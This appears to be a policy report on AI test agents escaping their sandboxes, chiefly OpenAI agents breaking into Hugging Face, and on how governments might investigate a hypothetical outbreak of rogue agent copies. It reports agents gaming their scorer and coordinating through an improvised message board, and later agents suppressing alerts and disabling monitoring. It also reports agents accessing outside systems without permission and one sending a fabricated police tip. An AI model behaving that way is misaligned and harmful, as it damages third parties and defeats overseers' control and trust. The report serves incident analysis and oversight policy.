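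Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Its staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator who pasted in attack commands from a criminal. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Responders to an outbreak could face the same refusals.

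OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the hackers had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research network. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had been using, and asked Hugging Face about the credentials.

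Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Neither company could have been sure from its own records, but their combined records pointed to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, eight days after the break-in ended.

### What OpenAI and its invited reviewers found

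OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August. The company attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of circumstances: some of the test's tasks were impossible, the models kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned goal. It also considers the behaviour part of a wider problem called reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as its developers intended.

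The report traces the agents' use of messages back to May. During a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board. OpenAI says the main model behind the attack was trained while this board and an unintended route to the internet were available. An investigator who looked only at the July test would have missed this history.

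OpenAI also ran new tests and found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the test's infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This suggests that the same model can be far more dangerous in a laboratory than in a product, though the figure is OpenAI's own.

On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of these outside researchers were from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the third was from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They say they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have worked separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

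The two reports differ on the purpose of the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for the test answers and went to Hugging Face because it might have them. The outside researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring system, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

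If the agents were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could remove much of the incentive by putting the answers out of reach. If they were trying to learn about the scorer, other systems that held information about it could also have been targets, and OpenAI would have a stronger reason to change what its training rewards. The company plans to improve both its security and its training, so its fixes don't depend entirely on its own account of what happened being right. Without the outside researchers, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

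Their review had limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. By then the company had already missed several chances to stop:

- On 26 May one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue.
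- On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service. They shut it down and made repairs.
- On 7 July OpenAI restarted its hacking tests.

The reviewers therefore focused on a period that began the day OpenAI restarted the tests. They did not examine how the company had investigated the earlier alerts or determine when it first knew about the unauthorised behaviour. In its report, OpenAI gives the dates and accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the message board. No outsider has publicly tested that explanation in the way the three researchers tested the account of the agents' behaviour.

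According to a letter from Senator Josh Hawley, they could not themselves run the main model, which he says accounted for 95 per cent of the attack activity. They therefore could not do the kind of controlled reruns that an AI safety institute might attempt. Hawley also accuses OpenAI of redacting many important details about the model. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

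METR wants companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these investigations would examine what drove an agent's behaviour and how training produced it. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* went further and called for the kind of access that the air-safety board has, required by law after serious incidents if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

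### The states use consumer law

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach to the state. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody had died or been injured, that the harm was not catastrophic, and that the law excludes the type of safety test OpenAI was running. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

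Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, officials would probably have called it cyber-espionage, named a threat group and eventually brought charges or imposed sanctions. The comparison shows how much the presumed actor matters, but it leaves out intent, which is a legitimate reason to treat the cases differently. A foreign spy service would have intended the break-in, and OpenAI says it did not.

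State attorneys general acted early. On 3 August, fifteen of them, all from outside California, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of records and to stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show that it could run them safely. They also warned that a court could penalise OpenAI if the records disappeared.

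The attorneys general cited consumer-protection and data-privacy law, but they listed records much like those an AI regulator would want, including safety procedures, staff complaints, earlier break-ins, and notes that agents had reportedly left for future versions of themselves. An agency's mission may therefore limit what it asks about less than one would expect, at least when lawyers are asking a known company to keep everything.

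Alabama followed with a subpoena. In the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the attorney general calls the event a "data breach" in the title and an "AI lab leak" in the text. The first term suggests careless storage of personal information, and the second suggests a dangerous experiment that got out. Neither closely fits his legal question, which was whether OpenAI had broken Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or its other consumer laws.

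California's inquiry went furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the breach in September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By 1 October he had also served a subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that he told a September conference his office was examining Anthropic too.

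On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents into other people's systems. The second is that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger outweighs any value unsafe testing has.

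In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, and rejects the idea of a rogue AI. He describes the breach as one of 80 known incidents, a figure that came from OpenAI, which had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these were cyberattacks. Even so, the July breach is harder to attribute to a rare combination of circumstances when other combinations evidently led to other failures.

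OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The company pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. Bonta's complaint contains allegations, not court findings.

California wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure conditions, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. It also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

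If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests would probably matter more than the money. Such an order would also remedy one of the causes.

### Washington and Brussels

An official confirmed on 30 September that the FTC had begun an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers that technology from Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies may pose to consumers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls this the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. However, Alabama had issued its subpoena more than a month earlier, so the FTC was first only at the federal level.

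Hawley, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened his inquiry with a letter to Altman on 9 September. A computer break-in is not an obvious subject for that subcommittee. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 questions and requested answers and documents by 1 October. The questions covered why OpenAI had continued testing and every earlier case in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. A subcommittee would normally need a subpoena to force a company to answer.

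Members of the House had already written to OpenAI asking for its internal incident logs by 24 August, but they received only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Representative Greg Casar complained to Altman that a six-day visit by hand-picked researchers was no substitute for releasing the records. He noted that the researchers had used AI for their analysis and could not themselves rule out errors in it.

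Less is publicly known about the agencies that would lead the response to a cyberattack. The attorneys general say Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI. The FBI had not announced an investigation by 24 September, but it often keeps investigations secret, so it may have opened one.

In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for assessing OpenAI's models. The Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Van Hollen cited the Hugging Face attack. His request suggests he thought the agencies lacked some of the information they needed.

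In Europe, the AI Office's August requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were the main known use of a law written for AI models. The office could hardly have compelled OpenAI to do anything in July, because its enforcement powers had not yet begun.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents accessed Australia's Medicare portal, which belongs to the benefits agency Services Australia, on 18 June, before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI notified the government 84 days later, on 10 September.

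In his complaint to a court in San Francisco, California's attorney general mentions agents obtaining non-public data from Australian government websites in June. He also mentions foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. He can raise the Australian data there because OpenAI is based in California and he claims that the company's testing was unsafe. He is not acting for the Australians whose data the agents may have reached.

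In Australia, the incident could concern the privacy regulator, the federal police and the Australian Signals Directorate. All three would need OpenAI to provide a record of what its agents had done and why.

A short reporting deadline for victims would not have prevented the delay, because it starts only when the victim becomes aware of the incident. If the victim has not noticed the agents, the developer may be the only one who can report them, and an outbreak without a developer might go unreported.

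### Visa forms, a false tip and other companies

Anthropic's test agents sent 20 visa applications to the State Department between May and August, the New York Times reported. Filling in a public form need not involve a break-in, so this case fits the label "AI failure" better than "cyberattack". But the official who spoke about it was Jay Clayton, the intelligence director.

In MeriTalk's account of his remarks, Clayton does not name a law that would have forced Anthropic to follow the government's instructions. The company had good reasons to follow them anyway, including its relations with the administration.

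Another of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. It went unnoticed for 72 days, until late September, according to TechRadar. The police had no obvious reason to suspect that the tip came from an AI company's test.

Agents broke into companies other than Hugging Face. Anthropic's models hacked three outside organisations during evaluations, and a malicious software package from one test ended up on 15 systems, including one at a security company. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and the software that connected its models to the tests. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" after one of its models reached the internet and hacked another company.

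Google's Gemini breached three companies in May, and Google took about four months to confirm it. In July, KQED had correctly warned that silence from Google and Meta did not mean their models had stayed contained. The public total is still uncertain. A Mitiga co-founder counted roughly 30 cases from the companies' disclosures but thinks the real number is above 80, and OpenAI alone reported more than 80 losses of control to California.

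| Case | Who learned of it, and when | Labels | Public inquiries and powers | Causes examined | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | The victim, within days; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began | "Security incident" (both companies); "AI lab leak" (Alabama); "public nuisance" (California) | Alabama and California: subpoenas; FTC: can demand documents; Congress: letters | Training, test set-up, monitoring, company culture | OpenAI stopped the tests and the main model; California's lawsuit is pending |
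| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | The Australian government, after 84 days | Unauthorised access (California) | California: part of the same lawsuit | OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring | Pending in the same lawsuit |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | Public by October; the forms date from May to August | A product that caused harm (Clayton) | US administration: instructions to the company, with no legal power named | Clayton gave none | Government told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a repeat |
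| Other companies (Anthropic, Meta, Google) | Google took about four months to confirm its case | "Misconfiguration" (Meta); operational failures (Anthropic) | FTC: industry-wide inquiry, can demand documents | Test environments with a route to the internet | Anthropic reviewed its tests |

The labels in the table were only loosely connected to who made inquiries. The officials who acted most visibly were lawyers with broad powers over companies. They would have had those powers under almost any label, but they needed a company to subpoena. The label "security incident" might have led instead to the cyber-defence agencies, and "AI lab leak" to an AI regulator.

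### Who provided the remedies

OpenAI acted before any public body ordered it to. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July it had stopped work with the model family behind most of the attack and locked away the weights, except for one version it found later. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. In August it said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

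These steps went further than the attorneys general had asked for in their letter, which concerned only hacking tests. But the company could reverse them. It decides which work may resume and under what conditions, and outsiders have no right to object. Bonta notes that in October OpenAI also reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

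Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode compares the breach with an outbreak of cyclospora, a parasite that causes stomach illness. A company linked to the outbreak, though not confirmed as its source, said it would withdraw its lettuce while the Food and Drug Administration investigated. Calvin complained that OpenAI, by contrast, was in effect saying that such a breach might happen again. He spoke before OpenAI stopped its main model, so the contrast is a little unfair. But a regulator looks for the source of a food outbreak, whereas OpenAI chose who would check its findings.

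In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies made joint promises that do not have the force of law. President Trump also signed it and called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could examine some causes that the METR and Redwood researchers did not, such as how managers respond to alerts. The usefulness of an audit would depend on how much access the company gave the auditor and whether anyone published the results. Clayton said the government must now make sure that the companies act on their promises.

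Government remedies were mostly requests, guidance and unfinished proceedings. Companies can ignore the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA. California's suit could produce a binding order, but the litigation may take years. TechTarget reports that members of Congress introduced a bill to require a way to shut AI systems down. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a regulator had written safety rules. Mother Jones reported in September that most AI bills had not received a committee vote.

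### Who saw the records

The most detailed work on causes used records that OpenAI held. OpenAI staff reviewed the agents' written reasoning and actions in millions of training and test runs. METR and Redwood had six days on OpenAI's premises to read records of the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked for broader access, with the complete records made available to independent researchers (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*).

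House members received part of the incident logs, and California received OpenAI's count of its losses of control. Officials can learn from such records how often containment failed and how staff responded. To test OpenAI's explanation of the behaviour, they would also need transcripts, details of how the agents were scored in training, and ideally a chance to run the model. OpenAI has kept the main model in restricted storage, so officials may still be able to run it.

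A state attorney general who received all the records would still have to choose a small part to examine, probably with OpenAI's help in finding it. By the end of September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of training and test data for more such activity. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that the search used some 7,000 graphics processors, cost more than $500,000 a day and could last for months.

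This gives the developer considerable influence over an inquiry even when it cooperates in good faith. OpenAI chose the week that the outside researchers studied, and only OpenAI could identify which of its agents' many runs were relevant. California has a different incentive because it needs to show that the company broke the law. Its claim about OpenAI's culture may be right, but it is an allegation in a lawsuit rather than an independent finding of the cause.

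All of these inquiries began with a company that had acknowledged that the agents were its own. In the example outbreak, the victims might, like Hugging Face, detect the break-in, save a log of every action and find the storage account where the copies kept their stolen credentials. But no developer would be searching its own network for the same credentials, and a subpoena to the storage company might produce only a false name and a stolen payment card.

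The altered model on the servers would be easier to obtain than OpenAI's was, because the copies include it. An AI institute could run it without asking permission, which Hawley says the METR and Redwood researchers could not do with OpenAI's. But the institute would not have the first instructions, the reason for the alteration, or the months of earlier runs that OpenAI used to trace back from July to a note about a missing file in May.

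## Could the agencies share one outbreak?

Police, cyber-defence agencies and AI testers could share most of the work on an AI agent outbreak, because they would all use the same disks, logs and payment records. But someone would have to save that evidence in the first few days, and no US agency clearly has that job. Secrecy and the threat of prosecution would cause longer disputes, because planning can reduce those problems but not remove them.

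### The first month

Suppose the FBI, CISA, the NSA and CAISSI all join the example outbreak in its first week. The dates below are invented.

On day 3, CISA notices that several hosting companies have reported the same altered model. Its priority is to get the servers disconnected and rebuilt, and their passwords changed. The FBI asks the hosting companies to preserve their records. CAISI wants complete disks, the notes the model's copies wrote for themselves and, if possible, the contents of each machine's memory, which could show what a copy was working on. Rebuilding a server destroys the disk's contents and the notes, and just switching it off erases the memory.

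The FBI can make companies preserve records only if they store or transmit data for others, so it could not compel many owners of hijacked servers. A small business trying to restore its website could wipe the disk the same day, along with any evidence on it.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, places evidence collection just before shutting agents down. According to The Vanguard USA, organisations following the practices should preserve whatever model weights and test environments an investigation needs. This suits a developer who controls all the machines, but in an outbreak hundreds of owners would have to preserve evidence separately, and most wouldn't know what to save.

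Some of the evidence may never have existed, because nobody would have set up the hijacked servers to record it. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme for the May 2026 workshop, the security specialist Kyriakos Lambros warns that investigations of AI agents fail unless someone has recorded the right information before the incident.

Responders could also leave some copies running and watch them, though those copies could keep spreading. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, wants response policies to cover whether to watch an AI system or stop it. She works for In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. She says it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, and recommends a short-term containment plan for that period.

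A reasonable compromise would be to save notes and logs from every server and complete disks from a few. Keeping 2,000 copies of a 60-gigabyte model would take 120 terabytes, and most of the copies would probably be identical. Half a gigabyte of notes and logs from each server would take one terabyte in total. Investigators could then keep complete disks from perhaps 50 machines and record a digital fingerprint of the model file on the rest, to find any copies that had changed. They could also cancel stolen passwords and access keys straight away without destroying evidence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this as an area that needs more work, because isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach other services.

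On day 9 the NSA intercepts messages between copies on foreign servers. The messages name the hosting companies that are slowest to close accounts. This information would help CISA, and the messages might show CAISI how the copies cooperate, but publishing them could reveal which foreign networks the NSA can monitor. The NSA can show them to officials with security clearances, but not to most hosting company staff, state attorneys general or outside researchers. Prosecutors might also avoid using them in court.

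The NSA could release a version without the sources, as intelligence agencies often do. A warning such as "Look for new accounts that follow this pattern" would be enough for a hosting company, but much less useful to a researcher, who would need the messages themselves as evidence of how the agents behave. If officials later announced that the copies had planned their spread together, the public would have to take this on trust.

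By day 15, CAISSI has identified the original model and asks its maker whether anything in training might have taught it to collect servers. The company may only be able to guess. Its lawyers know that the FBI is investigating and that lying to a federal agency is a crime, so they would probably advise short written answers that contain no guesses. Employees can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, although the company has no such right. The person who altered the model has even more reason to stay silent, and he may be the only one who knows what he changed.

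On day 22 the FBI seizes what looks like the earliest server, and CAISSI wants to run the copy of the agent stored on it. Police have to show a court that nobody has altered the evidence, but they can make an exact duplicate of the disk, check that its digital fingerprint matches the original's, and lock the original away. CAISSI could then run the duplicate on a sealed network. This would largely solve the problem for disks, though not for memory, which changes while the machine is running.

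Prosecutors may still object to the tests. If the copies ignore an order to stop, that could support a suspect's claim that he lost control of them, and prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that helps its case. An agency that wants a conviction therefore has some reason to postpone the test that would best explain the outbreak. The notes may also contain victims' card details, which investigators would have to remove before sharing the notes widely.

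### What RAND found about preparedness

RAND's July 2025 study, by Somani and colleagues, examined how governments and developers would detect, escalate and contain a loss of control, which it defines as when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The example outbreak would probably qualify if the copies had kept running after their operator lost control of them, but it might not if a criminal had ordered everything they did.

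The study found no consensus about which abilities could lead to a loss of control, what the best warning signs are or how safeguards would affect them. Detection relies mainly on tests before release and monitoring by the developers, with little independent checking. It is harder still for open models, because people can use and modify them unobserved. In the example outbreak, an abuse desk would probably notice something first, and it isn't part of the pre-release testing or the developers' monitoring.

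The lack of a threshold for an emergency response is part of a wider problem with escalation. Developers' published safety frameworks differ on when a risk should go to someone more senior, and to whom. Somani and colleagues recommend clear procedures and regular exercises, and want governments to consider mandatory reporting.

They consider firewalls, malware detection and similar defences essential for containment but say these may not be enough. The defences could fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They call for rapid, flexible containment and more research on how to achieve it.

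The recommendations divide these tasks among governments, developers, researchers and AI safety institutes without naming a lead agency. Several depend on a developer who can take part. The recommendation to track computing resources would help even without one, because 2,000 servers busy day and night might stand out if hosting companies compared their records.

Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that very little work covers what to do once an AI system is outside human control. His framework separates response (containing and neutralising the threat) from resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions to limit the damage).

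*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), offers a severity scale that could help with escalation. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments, and level 4 includes widespread incidents and measurable harm. At level 5, control has fundamentally failed, corrective measures don't work and harm occurs at scale. A single hosting company might put the example outbreak at level 2, while an official with everyone's reports could put it at level 4 on the same day, so the scale would work best if the reports went to one place.

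### A rehearsal with rogue agents

RAND has also rehearsed a much worse version of this event. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president.

In the first half, a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world for unknown reasons.

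The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they wanted an assertive response that would also deter a move against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought these responses were largely incompatible, so blaming the wrong party in the first week could rule out the right response in the second.

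They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included isolating data centres that might be compromised, strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and planning how to disable dangerous robots. In the example outbreak, saving disks would be another such measure, because every agency needs them and they can be saved before the cause is known.

The players wanted someone to capture versions of the model and analyse them quickly, trace their origin or owner, and establish whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. They weren't sure who should do this. Many noted that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might need to partner with AI laboratories. Such a partnership would be awkward if one of those laboratories had made the model.

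Participants in all four runs said current US capabilities for shutting down selected machines were poor. They also wanted a plan written before the crisis. In two runs, they discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should help, for example by destroying machines that might be dangerous.

These results are useful but limited. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four groups, and one group had a single official and eleven analysts. The researchers designed the exercise to collect ideas, and they plan further runs with more developed options.

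We also learn little from the exercise about how agencies would share evidence. The players were advising a president, and nobody had to decide whether to wipe a server or who could examine a disk. RAND says its government participants came from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence community. It does not list the departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which would lead the two main parts of a real response, although each has an office in the intelligence community.

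Other rehearsals have been smaller or about different problems. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a workshop in Washington where participants had to act on ambiguous intelligence about a potential loss of control. Brennen's organisation runs 60-minute role-plays about AI failures, including one where a data scientist finds that a tool for detecting fake videos is biased. Participants in NIST's workshop discussed tabletop exercises on failures of AI agents. An outbreak exercise would test more if it gave the FBI, CISA and CAISSI one infected server and made them agree on what to do with it by the end of the day.

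### Five ways to divide the work

Congress could put one agency permanently in charge. The closest proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would report incidents to Homeland Security within 15 days. Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

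A permanent lead agency could settle the day 3 dispute in an hour, and hosting companies would know whom to call. It could also practise beforehand, which a group formed during the crisis can't do. The main objection is that the agency's usual work would shape its decisions. A department that exists to restore systems may be too willing to lose evidence, and developers would be less candid with an agency that could fine them.

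The Kill Switch Act would not cover the example outbreak. It applies only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Training the example model would cost around $12 million, if a rented processor performs 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour for $3. The original maker couldn't obey a shutdown order anyway, because it doesn't control the copies. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that preceded the bill by days.

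Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the NSA a permanent role before models are released. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require developers of covered models to give the agency access to them, along with information about training and safety tests. The NSA would normally have 30 days for its review. If a reviewed model later caused an outbreak, the NSA's records could save weeks, but the agency shares little with the public. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do these reviews.

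Politicians may resist giving one body control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. That dispute concerns Congress, but departments also have jurisdictions to protect.

A temporary coordination group would avoid that fight, and Directive 41 already provides one. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan similarly calls for adding AI incidents to existing response doctrine and teams, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The group could add CAISSI on the first day and agree on how many disks to save. But the group can't overrule its members, so if the FBI refused to release a disk, CAISSI could only appeal to the White House. The Justice Department's task force could settle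 disputes among prosecutors, but it has no authority over the other agencies. The Super Intelligence Force could propose a stronger arrangement in its report to the president, due in February.

An accident-style inquiry would have its own legal right to the evidence, a major advantage over a group that has to negotiate for access. Under the aviation rule, the FBI takes priority if the circumstances suggest an intentional crime, but the safety inquiry continues. The closest proposals for AI are Senator Markey's investigative board and METR's call for independent root-cause investigations, but no one seems to be sponsoring a similar priority rule.

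The rule would need a different trigger for an outbreak, because the stolen cards alone would give the FBI priority. Congress could give the FBI priority only when there is evidence that a person intended the agents to spread. The FBI would object, with some justification, that it may need to seize servers before it can find such evidence. Requiring that both agencies receive a verified copy of every disk would matter more than which of them had priority.

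An independent board that assigns no blame could do the most to encourage candour. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes the ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on 18 November 2026. The bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to find the causes of major incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. The board couldn't regulate anyone, and its reviews wouldn't assign civil or criminal liability. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, links the bill's introduction to recent technology outages.

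The board could investigate the example outbreak even if no company was responsible, since its remit would include attacks linked to AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. But a majority of members would have to vote for an investigation, and they might not vote until the evidence on the disks was gone. The board would also be part of CISA, and it might have to investigate CISA's advice to wipe servers. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have put the earlier board inside Homeland Security too.

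A promise not to assign blame also has limits. Prosecutors could still get the company's records in other ways, and a lawyer would notice if the law let prosecutors use an employee's statements to the board. In aviation, US law keeps the safety board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI could encourage companies to speak more freely, though it would annoy victims who wanted to use the findings to claim compensation.

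A central desk that received every report and passed it to the right agencies would help earliest. Companies that have a control incident may now have to deal with CISA, CAISSI and the NSA. The House Science Committee has considered a narrower desk. Its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333*, which Representative Deborah Ross offered, would have NIST consult CISA and run a programme to collect and track voluntary reports of AI flaws. At the May workshop, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University went further and recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports.

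CISA could adapt its new reporting form. According to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026), CISA designed the form to make related attacks easier to spot. Anyone can report without signing in, the form takes an estimated 30 minutes, and victims can send malicious code through a separate form. A question about whether the victim found a large model file would add little work. An automatic reply could tell victims to save the notes and logs before wiping anything.

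A desk can't make anyone act on a report or stop the recipients from arguing. If it sent everything to the FBI, it would also discourage companies from giving CAISI the explanations it needs.

| Arrangement | Closest proposal for AI | Cleaning servers or saving evidence | Secret findings | Candid developers | Tests on police evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent lead agency | AI Kill Switch Act | Can decide at once | Depends on the agency | Less likely if it can also punish | Needs legal power over the police |
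| Temporary coordination group | 2025 AI Action Plan | Can agree on a rule but not impose it | Helps members with clearances | Little change | Can negotiate duplicates |
| Accident-style inquiry | Markey's board; METR's proposal | Has a legal right to evidence | Can publish unclassified findings | More likely, unless police take over | Police keep originals and share duplicates |
| Independent board without blame | ROOT CAUSE Act | Probably arrives too late | Can publish unclassified findings | Most likely | Can wait for the police to finish |
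| Central reporting desk | H.R. 9333 substitute, for AI flaws | Can tell victims what to save | Can share victims' unclassified reports | More likely if reports are confidential | No effect |

The desk and the independent board are the strongest combination, because the desk would work in the first days and the board after the arrests. The coordination group could manage the weeks between them. A permanent lead would be worth the political fight mainly if the group could not settle the dispute over disks, and an inexpensive exercise could test whether it can.

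### Working across three countries

Suppose the three countries in the example outbreak are the United States, with 1,200 of the servers, the Netherlands, with 600, and China, with 200.

A US judge's warrant gives the FBI no authority under Dutch law to enter a server in Amsterdam, let alone to delete files there. If an American company controls data on a Dutch server, a US warrant can require the company to hand it over, but this won't work with a local Dutch firm. All three countries could claim the right to try whoever launched the copies, because that person damaged computers in each one.

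The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty from 2001, would help with the Dutch servers. The United States, the Netherlands, Britain and Australia have joined it, but China has not. Each member must keep a contact point open 24 hours a day. The FBI could ask Dutch police through that contact point to preserve data for at least 60 days, then make a formal request for the data. If the owner of a hijacked server lawfully agreed, the convention would let US investigators copy the server's data directly from abroad.

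These tools are for criminal investigations, so investigators could use them if the outbreak were classed as a crime, but not if it were classed only as an AI failure. CAISI can't use the convention to request a disk from the Netherlands. The FBI could obtain one and share it, but the Netherlands may restrict evidence to the case it was sent for. The FBI should therefore state in its initial request that AI testers will need a copy.

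Regulators sometimes have authority over a company even when they have none over a server. The European Commission can question a model's maker in the United States or China if the maker offers the model in the EU. The FTC can share investigative material with foreign agencies in consumer-protection cases under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006. Nine countries and the EU formed a looser network of AI safety institutes in 2024, which its members could use to compare test results. None of these bodies could make a Dutch hosting company disconnect a machine on the night of an outbreak.

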